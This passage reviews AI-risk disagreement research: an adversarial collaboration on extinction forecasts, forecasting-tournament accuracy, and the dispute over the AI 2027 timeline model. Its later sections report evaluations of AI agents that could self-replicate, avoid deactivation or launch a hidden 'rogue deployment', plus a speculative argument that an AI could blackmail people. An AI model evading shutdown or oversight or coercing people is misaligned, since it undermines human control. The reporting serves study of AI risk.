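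Koçak and colleagues also removed pairs in which both arguments came from the same person, so they lost any case where a guest came back and contradicted an earlier interview. That makes sense for studying how people disagree with one another, but such contradictions are among the most useful events for a tracker, and some of the 40 discarded pairs on existential risk could be concessions.

The paper also doesn't assess whether the arguments are sound, so a chain built on an elementary mistake counts as much as a careful one. The pessimistic arguments about existential risk include the claim that AI sex devices will make men unnecessary. One host chose all the guests. We therefore can't use the sample to determine how common a view is among experts, or whether a side's best arguments are in it.

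### A catalogue of both sides' arguments

The catalogue that the team assembled after comparing the pairs may be the most useful result for tracking. The models grouped arguments that rely on the same causal story, which gave 38 optimistic and 32 pessimistic stories about existential risk. Koçak and colleagues then arranged the stories by hand under five questions.

One question is whether people can engineer an AI's motives and keep control of it. This question covers the exchange from the shutdown example. Five guests make the objection about evolved drives, and twelve make the argument about goals. The catalogue puts the objection and the reply on the same page but has no arrows showing that one answers the other, so somebody would have to draw them.

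The sorting of guests into optimists and pessimists about existential risk is rough in places. At the Munk Debate, Melanie Mitchell argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Four guests who made a similar argument count as optimists, but another, who said that talk of an AI uprising hides the real dangers of today's systems, counts as a pessimist. Someone who looked only among the optimists for people who should answer Mitchell's opponents would miss that guest.

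## The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

A model that compares two podcast interviews has to infer which disagreements matter most to the speakers. Researchers can also bring the opponents together and ask them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered adversarial collaboration, a method for doing this, because he was frustrated with scholars who talked past each other and cited only the evidence that suited them. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* describes four main steps: the opponents work out exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would settle the matter, collect it together, and publish the results jointly, whichever side the results favour.

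People who take part in adversarial collaborations rarely abandon their theories. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in one and asked whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs. About 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none, and 41% answered, in effect, "it's complicated". One person in the last group had learned when their opponent's intuition holds and when their own does. A record of objections would have to show this outcome as a partial concession by both sides.

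The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI risk in April and May 2023. It had run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the year before. According to Hadshar, the tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting events over the next year or two. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, although the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments. Some readers, including Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had never properly understood the case for concern. The new project gave a smaller group far more time to do so.

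### Eight weeks of discussion

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* followed in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasons well. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended them.

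The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material on AI risk, and most of them questioned outside experts in three one-hour sessions. Both groups argued on a private forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with an opponent, where the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

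A crux had to be a question about the near future, usually one that would have an answer by 2030. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and chose four for forecasts that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event it described was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

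Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six cited the response of policymakers and the public, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. One moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of it, and one gave no reason. A tracker who counted every lower estimate as a concession would have credited the sceptics' arguments with changes that were due to recent news.

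### The value of knowing the answer

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each crux by its value of information, which is how much a person should expect the answer to change their belief. In their example, a concerned participant starts with an estimate of 25% and finds a crux with a 20% chance of happening. The estimate falls to 6.2% if it happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't.

Weighted by probability, these numbers must average to the original estimate: 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. Someone whose numbers averaged 15% would expect to become less worried, and so should be less worried now. This constraint also let the researchers calculate each person's estimate for the case where the event doesn't happen, without asking for it.

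If C is the crux and U is the catastrophe, the value of information is

VOI = P(C) · D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(¬C) · D(P(U | ¬C), P(U))

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) measures the size of a move from p to q. The logarithms are there because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a change from 15% to 18%. With logarithms to base 10, the fall to 6.2% scores 0.054 and the rise to 29.7% scores 0.0025, so the weighted average is about 0.013. An oracle who knew whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.244 to the same person. The crux is therefore worth about 5% as much as the oracle.

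The median concerned participant's best question was worth about that much, and the median sceptic's was worth nearly 10% of an oracle's value. One sceptic, called Eve in the Forecasting Research Institute's published data (*adversarial-collab*), gave a 15% chance that the AI-driven cyberattacks described in one question would happen. Eve's estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 3% whether or not they happened, so the question was worth nothing to Eve.

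The median person in each group expected to learn nothing about AI risk from several popular topics, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release.

For each group, the most informative question was whether people it trusted would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most from whether the median superforecaster came to put the risk at 5% or more, and the concerned group from whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates. The median sceptic would ignore those researchers completely. One sceptic wrote, "They seem to think very differently to me," and saw little reason to follow them if they changed their minds.

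### The best shared crux

A question can be informative to two people without reducing their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated a question's value of discrimination, which is how much less the two should expect to disagree once they know the answer.

In an ideal case, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both think extinction is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Once 2030 comes, they will agree almost completely. Ann and Ben's hidden disagreement about a treaty, in the probability tree example, had the same structure.

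Nobody in the project found a question like that for the two groups. The best one was whether ARC Evals (now METR), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". One of the two versions of this question was the most effective at reducing disagreement for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

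Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%. The researchers combine the two by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22.17%. Weighting the two possible gaps by this probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, report 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%. By either method, the best shared crux reduces the gap by only about a twentieth.

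The table shows why. Blake hardly changes position in either case. If the abilities appear, Yael becomes more worried and the gap grows. The two are likely to end up closer only because evaluators will probably not find the abilities, which would reassure Yael.

Low estimates also leave little room for change. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%. 2030 is also early in a forecast that runs to 2100, and there may be better questions that nobody thought of. The researchers didn't ask how people would react to several surprises together, so a combination of cruxes might close much more than 5% of the gap.

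Individual pairs also differ a lot from the typical one. For Flint, a sceptic at 1.1%, and Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, answering the same question would remove 23% of the disagreement. Other pairs would end up further apart. Some concerned participants said that a positive finding would make them less worried, because it would show that evaluators could catch dangerous abilities in time.

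Answering some questions would widen the gap between a typical pair. Riley's estimate would fall to 15% if the five safety researchers became much less worried and rise to about 34% if they didn't. The sceptic, Claire, would stay at practically zero either way. Riley and Claire both think the researchers probably won't change their minds, so the two should expect the answer to increase their disagreement by about three points.

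### What each side knew about the other's arguments

At the end of the project, the researchers asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. They grouped the answers and compared the arguments the sceptics gave for their own position with those their opponents gave for it.

| Sceptics' arguments for lower risk | Listed in the concerned group's summary? |
|---|---|
| Many things would have to go wrong | Yes |
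| Killing everyone is hard | Yes |
| Theory without real examples deserves little weight | Yes |
| People will probably manage to control AI | Yes |
| There is little evidence that AI will want to harm people | Not separately |
| 2100 is too soon | Not separately |

Yael and Quentin each came close to one of the two missing arguments. Yael wrote that an AI might see no point in killing everybody, and Quentin called the delay in fitting AI into the economy the sceptics' most interesting point. The sceptics reproduced five of the concerned group's six arguments: that progress is fast, that past rates are a poor guide to a new technology, that making AI safe is technically hard, that AI developers have reasons to be incautious, and that AI systems with many different goals would seek power and survival (known as instrumental convergence). They missed the sixth, that many things would have to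 go right for humanity to survive.

Writing as one of the concerned, Blake reproduced the complaint about unanswered objections, accusing the sceptics of having "no convincing argument as to why instrumental convergence shouldn't be an existential concern".

This is good evidence that ignorance of each other's arguments doesn't explain most of the disagreement, but the researchers themselves judged how well the lists matched. During the project, they didn't directly ask participants whether the other group understood them, and some said unprompted that it didn't. A stricter test would have let each participant accept or reject an opponent's summary of their arguments. Even an opponent who summarized an argument accurately might not have thought of a reply to it.

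Some of the sceptics' arguments did get replies. One was that AI trained on human data would learn human values. Stella, a concerned participant, answered this objection by arguing that a system could copy human behaviour in training without the mental processes behind it, and then act differently in new situations. Other sceptics thought extinction would require great advances in robotics, and Quentin answered that an AI could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it. The argument that a capable AI might avoid violence and deception because they have serious downsides got only a partial answer, that control of Earth's resources would be worth the trouble. These matches are approximate, because Rosenberg and colleagues mostly list the arguments by side rather than by exchange, so Stella and Quentin may have been replying to somebody else.

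Even if every objection had received an answer as good as Stella's, the sceptics would not have had to change their estimates much. Each answer removes one reason for thinking the risk is low, and the sceptics had several others. After two months, the participants had understood and discussed most of the main objections, but the two medians still differed by a factor of more than 160.

### Four disagreements

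Rosenberg and colleagues identify four questions behind much of the gap.

1. **How long will it take for AI to far surpass people at everything that matters?** Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would beat people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected many important tasks to remain in human hands, robots to lag behind, and people to hold back from using powerful AI widely.
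2. **How often will AI systems develop goals that lead to extinction?** Blake pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but nobody tries to exterminate them worldwide. The concerned group replied that AI needn't want anyone dead, since it could kill us by using up the resources we live on.
3. **Will it remain hard to kill everyone?** This explains only part of the gap. When asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, which would leave many survivors, the concerned median was 32% and the sceptical median only 1%.
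4. **How well will society respond?** Sceptics expected people to notice early signs of danger and act on them. The concerned group expected competition to make AI companies careless.

These are mostly disagreements about what will happen and why, as *Why They Disagree* found for existential risk. They also depend on the time frame. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance of at least one severe outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being, in the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave 30%. The concerned group expected most of that danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over the whole period.

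### Arguments with many steps

A disagreement about what counts as evidence lay behind the four questions. The concerned group was willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics thought such arguments usually fail in practice, and wanted evidence of an AI actually doing something dangerous. Scott Alexander's panel on AI risk had come to suspect that the two sides differed in this way.

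One concerned participant, Teshi, noticed that both groups multiplied probabilities but used different lists of events. Sceptics listed the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are four, and each has a 50% chance once the previous ones have happened, the risk of extinction is about 6%. Teshi's side listed the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If there are four of those with the same probabilities, the chance of survival is about 6% and the risk of extinction is about 94%. Both calculations are valid, so if they give different answers, somebody has listed the wrong steps or given them the wrong probabilities. People who start with different lists can argue for a long time without discussing the same step.

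Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups "often talk past each other". They warn that concerned readers may be disappointed that sceptics offer few specific refutations of the arguments for AI risk and repeat that the distant future is hard to predict. Sceptical readers may be just as disappointed to get more theory when they ask exactly how a threat would arise.

It is hard to say whether the sceptics' general distrust answers a specific argument. Many persuasive theories about new technology have been wrong, which is a reason to doubt the argument's conclusion, but this doesn't identify the faulty step. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can likewise say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. The fairest record would say that the sceptics have given a reason to lower confidence in the whole argument but haven't answered its individual steps.

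### Disputes over the wording

Readers of the report criticised several of the questions. One thought extremely bad outcomes from AI were perhaps five times as likely as human extinction, and found the focus on extinction confusing. Someone with that view could be as worried as the concerned group and still give a much lower probability of extinction. The same reader couldn't tell what would count as AI "displacing" humans. The term might cover people who follow the advice of AI systems that faithfully serve them, or people who gradually turn themselves into machines. Both could happen in a future most people would like, so the 405-year gap between the groups' dates may partly reflect different readings of the question.

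Another reader asked what it means to avoid deactivation in the wild. It might only require an AI to rent computers from several cloud companies and start a new copy whenever somebody shut one down, or it might require breaking into secure private data centres, which would take a team of human engineers. James, one of the sceptics, similarly complained that an AI could meet all three conditions "only barely", without ever leaving the laboratory or harming anyone. Blake and Yael may therefore have imagined different events when they answered the same forecasting question.

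Wording also seems to explain one of the strangest results. Both groups considered instrumental convergence important, but the median participant in each group placed no value on a question about whether researchers would publish four demonstrations of it. One participant thought such demonstrations were too easy to produce to be informative, and another said the answer depended entirely on who was judging.

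The forecasts were unstable too. One question asked about two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if these happened. When the same group spent about an hour on a version of the question, the median was 17%, lower than their estimate without any disasters. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. This suggests that many of the crux scores are rough, since they depend on estimates like these.

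### Where the METR question stands

METR has since published findings that bear on the shared crux. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main conclusion was that the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which they would run on their own without people knowing. But METR also judged, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company.

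An AI that can't hide from an investigation would probably struggle to avoid deactivation, so these findings don't meet the third condition. They come much closer to a positive answer than most sceptics expected in 2023, when their median estimate for 2030 was 1%. The agents METR assessed date from early 2026, and evaluators have until the end of 2030.

Laboratory tests also don't settle whether AI models could replicate on their own outside a test. *SOCK* (2025) cites earlier studies in which AI agents tried to copy themselves and avoided shutdown. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests individual tasks that replication would require, such as deploying a copy across a network, rather than the whole process. A model that fails an essential task presumably can't replicate on its own, but one that passes them all may still be unable to combine them outside a test.

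If METR or a similar group concludes that the abilities have appeared, Blake and Yael's forecasts imply that they will disagree more than before. They were expected to move closer together only if the abilities did not appear.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

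| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

This counts against the assumption, common among the sceptics, that the world usually changes slowly. But both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than simple rules such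 as predicting no change.

The results can't show whose view of AI risk to trust. People who did well on the short-range questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks than people who did badly. The scores also don't apply directly to the 2023 groups, because most of the sceptics were superforecasters from the tournament, while the concerned participants came mainly from outside it.

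One question in the 2023 project was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving a famous mathematical problem, either the Collatz conjecture or one of the unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems. The official answer depends on a panel's view of whether AI supplied the key pieces of the solution. The sceptics thought this more likely than the concerned participants did, with median forecasts of 20% and 10%. By the participants' own forecasts, though, the answer should hardly change anyone's mind about risk. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 20% if AI solved such a problem and 23.75% if it didn't.

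### A dispute that experiments could test

An adversarial collaboration can produce more agreement when the opponents don't have to wait for future events to settle their dispute. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues studied a dispute about how people judge the make-up of a crowd. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and two camps disagreed about whether they overestimate it even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where they live.

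Language models extracted each camp's claims, organised them to show the central disagreements, and suggested experiments. The researchers refined the designs and preregistered two experiments. They varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnicity of the participants' communities to separate the effect of being rare in the display from the effect of being rare in daily life. Participants overestimated the share of minority faces, and overestimated it more when the group was also a minority in their community. After seeing the results, the two camps moved closer together in their confidence in the key hypotheses.

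Mellers and colleagues didn't compare their method with an adversarial collaboration without AI, so the models may have contributed little to the agreement. They suggest that AI can make a collaboration easier to start and can serve as an impartial observer, which may help both camps see the process as fair. The AI-risk project already had human moderators in that role, but it had no experiment that could show within the eight weeks whether Blake or Yael was closer to the truth about 2100.

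## The AI 2027 forecast and its critics

The results of the adversarial collaboration list most arguments by side, so readers can rarely trace an objection to the reply it received. The 2025 dispute about the AI 2027 forecast is much easier to trace, because the forecasters published their code, a critic published a detailed critique of it, and the forecasters replied point by point.

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a month-by-month story. In the story, an AI company automates coding in March 2027, and its systems then speed up AI research so much that superintelligence arrives within the year. AI kills everyone in one of the two endings. Nearly a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

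A separate model supports the date by forecasting when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two methods uses METR's measurements of AI "time horizons". An 80% time horizon of one hour means an AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a person an hour. The method extends the trend in time horizons until they are long enough for a superhuman coder, and allows for AI speeding up AI research.

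In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the model and its roughly 300 lines of code, and wrote *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), which is almost as long as the write-up it criticises. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked the critique for factual errors before it came out.

### A curve that reaches infinity

Lifland gave a 45% chance that time horizons would grow "superexponentially", meaning faster than exponentially. Infinitely many curves fit that description, and the model uses one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon starts at 15 minutes and doubles after 4.5 months, then after another 4.05, then after another 3.6.

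If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

T + T(1 − α) + T(1 − α)² + … = T · (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

However large n becomes, this total never exceeds T/α. With T = 4.5 and α = 0.1, the horizon doubles infinitely many times within 45 months. Solving for the horizon H after t months gives

H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

The formula gives a horizon of about 38 hours after two years, about 9,900 hours (roughly five years of full-time work) after three, and infinity after 45 months. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a negative number with an imaginary part.

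The starting horizon does not appear in T/α, so it does not affect when the curve reaches infinity. A Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

The curve also makes the forecast date less sensitive to disagreements about what a superhuman coder needs. One forecaster required a time horizon of a month and a half, while Lifland required ten years, 80 times as long. On this curve, before accounting for AI's help with research, AI reaches the longer horizon only about eight months after the shorter one. If the doubling time stayed at 4.5 months, the gap would be 28 months.

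As titotal accepts, a curve that eventually breaks down can still be a reasonable approximation for a few years. But titotal objects that such an odd curve needs strong evidence and that the write-up offered little. METR had only eleven data points. To show how little these points narrow the choice of curve, titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters. Both matched the data about equally well, but one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

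### Running the model backwards

The model multiplies the speed of AI research by a factor that grows as AI improves. In Lifland's version, the factor rises from about 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when superhuman coders arrive. The code raised the factor by the same ratio at each step, so halfway to superhuman coders it was √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06.

The formula can also be applied to years before 2025, so titotal ran it backwards. For 2022 it gave a factor of around 0.6, which would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down. The model also implied that research in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had estimated that AI made it only 3% to 30% faster. The forecasters had therefore contradicted themselves, which readers could see without taking any view about the future.

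### Two replies, six months apart

Lifland replied within five hours in a comment on behalf of himself and Daniel Kokotajlo. They conceded several mistakes and awarded titotal $500 under a scheme that pays for finding errors. They had not looked closely at the part about research speed and said they probably would not, because it mostly concerned the original model and Lifland had since released an updated one. They added that the speed-up seemed "pretty reasonable intuitively".

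The code for research speed contained a significant bug. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), which the forecasters published in December, explains that Lifland had meant to apply the equal ratios only to the extra speed, the part of the factor above 1. The halfway value should have been 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. Fixing this moved the model's median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. A tracker who stopped updating the record in June would have listed the most productive objection in the critique as one the forecasters had briefly considered and set aside.

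| Objection | Reply | What changed | Did titotal accept the reply? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The curve reaches infinity on the same date from any starting horizon | A shorter starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling | Same type of curve, with α now uncertain and usually nearer 8% | Not stated | Answered, though Lifland calls the choice of curve "fairly arbitrary" |
| There is little reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth | There are better arguments for it, and 45% was too low | More weight on such growth | No | Disputed |
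| The research speed-up contradicts the forecasters' own estimates | The code had a bug | Formula corrected, median nine months later | Not stated | Conceded and fixed |
| A widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model | True, but a real model curve would have made new data look more favourable | New graph and caption | Not stated | Conceded, but called unimportant |
| The write-up fits a curve to scores on an AI research test, and the code ignores it | The fit informed the forecasters' guesses | Wording clarified, test dropped from the next model | Not stated | Unclear wording conceded, use of judgment disputed |
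| An argument about shorter release delays points the wrong way | Agreed | Argument removed | Not stated | Conceded and fixed |
| Many different curves fit the data | Agreed, but forecasting is still worth trying | No direct change | No | Premise conceded, conclusion disputed |
| People should not base life decisions on a model this weak | They have to guess anyway, and a flawed model helps | Disclaimer added about intuitive judgment | Not stated | Disputed |

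The fourth column is mostly blank because titotal has not gone through the reply in the discussion under the critique. On 31 December 2025, a reader there asked for a verdict on the forecasters' next model. Titotal answered in January, after a quick look, that he was "not super excited" about returning to the subject and still wanted to see the model tested against real data. That answer supports a "no" in two rows. For the other rows, it is unknown what titotal thinks of the reply or whether he has read it.

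Titotal originally wrote that the write-up left out one of the model's inputs, and called the omission a falsehood. The input was in a table, so titotal also conceded the point, apologised and corrected the text, but maintained that readers would still get the wrong impression.

The forecasters have a good answer to the objection about nanoseconds. They argue that the speed of the next doubling should depend on how capable AI already is. If we follow their curve back to 15 nanoseconds, the next doubling takes about 16 years and the curve doesn't reach infinity for more than 160 years. The Reddit user changed the starting point to 15 nanoseconds but should also have slowed the next doubling.

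The forecasters' case for faster-than-exponential growth is weaker. An AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because there would be no length at which it starts to fail. If AI can get there with a finite amount of computing power, the curve has to bend upwards at some point. In their April write-up, the forecasters mentioned this argument but doubted that horizons would ever be infinite. By December it was their main argument. Even if it is right, the bend could come late, whereas the model's curve bends from the start. Lifland guesses that the effect becomes substantial when horizons reach weeks or months, so he finds the model's curve too aggressive at short horizons.

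Lifland and Kokotajlo's first reply about life decisions was a deflection. Titotal had asked whether their model was good enough to rely on, and they called it the "least bad" one available. A reader of the LessWrong copy of titotal's post objected that analyses aren't graded on a curve. The December reply is better. It uses the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which pays off over decades. Either choice involves a guess about how soon AI will change the job market, even if the person refuses to state a probability. Titotal advised choosing plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland mostly agreed, but added that nobody can tell which plans those are without a rough idea of what is likely.

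Some of the remaining dispute is about standards, which no correction to the code would settle. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz attributes much of it to disagreement over how closely a model must match past data, and he thinks titotal sometimes asks for too much.

### "It doesn't change the conclusion"

In June, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that the critique was not strong enough to overturn their core conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were "a serious possibility". They added that it would not significantly change their overall median. People often respond to technical criticism by saying that their conclusion still holds. Whether that answers the criticism depends on which conclusion they mean and whether anyone has redone the calculation.

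The forecasters later did redo it. With all the corrections, Lifland's version of the simpler method changed as follows.

| | Original model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for a superhuman coder | August 2027 | November 2029 |
| Chance of one by the end of 2027 | about 55% | about 30% |

The first claim held up, since most people would call a 30% chance of something this important a serious possibility. The second held up less well, because the model's median moved by 27 months. Lifland crossed out the sentence about the overall median and wrote that a significant change was plausible. Nine of those months came directly from titotal's objections. The rest came from another critic, Peter Johnson, from problems the forecasters found themselves, and from changes that titotal influenced less directly. A forecaster could have dismissed several of these corrections individually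 as too small to matter.

The claim that survived, "a serious possibility", was also harder to refute because it had no probability attached. Lifland thought that even someone who ruled out superexponential growth should give superhuman coders by the end of 2027 more than a 10% chance. If 10% also counts as serious, hardly any correction could have changed the conclusion. The reply would have been more informative if the forecasters had said beforehand what probability would be too low to count as serious.

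A conclusion can also survive an objection because it never depended much on the argument being challenged. Lifland's two methods gave medians of August 2027 and December 2028, but his own median at the time was 2030, because he expected factors they left out to cause delays. He had already allowed for errors in the model, so he could reasonably revise his forecast by less than the model's output changed. But readers persuaded by the model had made no such allowance. The same LessWrong reader said that smart people finding functions to fit their intuitions is "a completely different kind of evidence" from extending a trend. The reply "it doesn't change our conclusion" should have prompted those persuaded by the model to ask what the conclusion was based on.

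Kokotajlo and Alexander had shared the graph with new results from OpenAI's models, which landed close to the curve. Critics said the graph exaggerated the evidence. The forecasters pointed out that in 2025 the curve ran higher than a typical run of the model, so the same results would have looked even better against the real forecast. This is a fair answer to that charge, but it doesn't excuse showing people a curve that the model had not produced, and the forecasters apologised for that.

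### What later events can and can't answer

For most of the following year, AI progress lagged behind the story. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the most important quantity, how much AI speeds up AI research, was only 17% of the predicted level by the forecasters' own estimate. Titotal commented in January that METR's plain exponential had held up and the superexponential prediction had not. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time in 2025 at roughly 3.5 months, half METR's long-run figure of seven. That could be a new, faster exponential or part of a curve that keeps bending upwards.

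In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) went further than the December reply. It said that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon a fully automated coder would need and because different views on superexponential growth lead to vastly different dates. This is close to what titotal had said fourteen months earlier. The update also added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

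Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

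The story's date therefore looks much better than it did when titotal attacked the model, though the model itself does not. Even the most aggressive version of its August 2026 successor had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November. If superhuman coders do arrive in 2027, the original median of August 2027 will be closer to the actual date than the corrected one of November 2029, partly because a bug made AI in the model help with research too much too early. Even then, titotal would have been right to point out the bug.

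If the predicted AI arrived in 2027, that would not show that the forecast's growth curve, which goes to infinity, was right either. Titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the data, without endorsing any of them. One was an ordinary exponential with the faster doubling time of 2024 and 2025, and it reached the less demanding of the forecasters' two thresholds in mid-2027.

One of titotal's claims was that a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself explosively through better software alone, would not work. METR's later estimate of a doubled pace is some evidence against that claim, though doubling is far from explosive.

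### The joint text with the authors of "AI as Normal Technology"

Titotal attacked the model behind the forecast, while the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject its picture of the future. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month as AI 2027, they argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. A guide on their newsletter of the same name has a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views.

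In July 2025, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. That November, the two essayists and three of the forecasters published a list of eleven points on which they agreed, with the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft. The list, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), has no agreed experiment or scored cruxes, unlike the adversarial collaboration on AI risk.

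Its main achievement was to define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, like "humans in the cloud". This definition allowed each side to make a concession. The forecasters accepted that AI will broadly be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, because people will move to the tasks that AI can't do and those tasks will limit the pace of research. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that their view will have failed if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade. Much of the apparent contradiction between the two essays was a disagreement about when, or whether, this will happen.

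The two sides also agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend, that current AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret, rapid jump in AI abilities would be dangerous. Both favoured more transparency from AI companies and more expertise in government.

The text states several remaining disagreements. Kapoor and Narayanan think that strong AGI can't be built in a laboratory because it will require feedback from the real world, which takes time. The forecasters expect AI progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research. The two sides also disagree about how much test scores reveal about performance in real jobs, and about whether other safeguards could contain a superhuman AI with the wrong goals.

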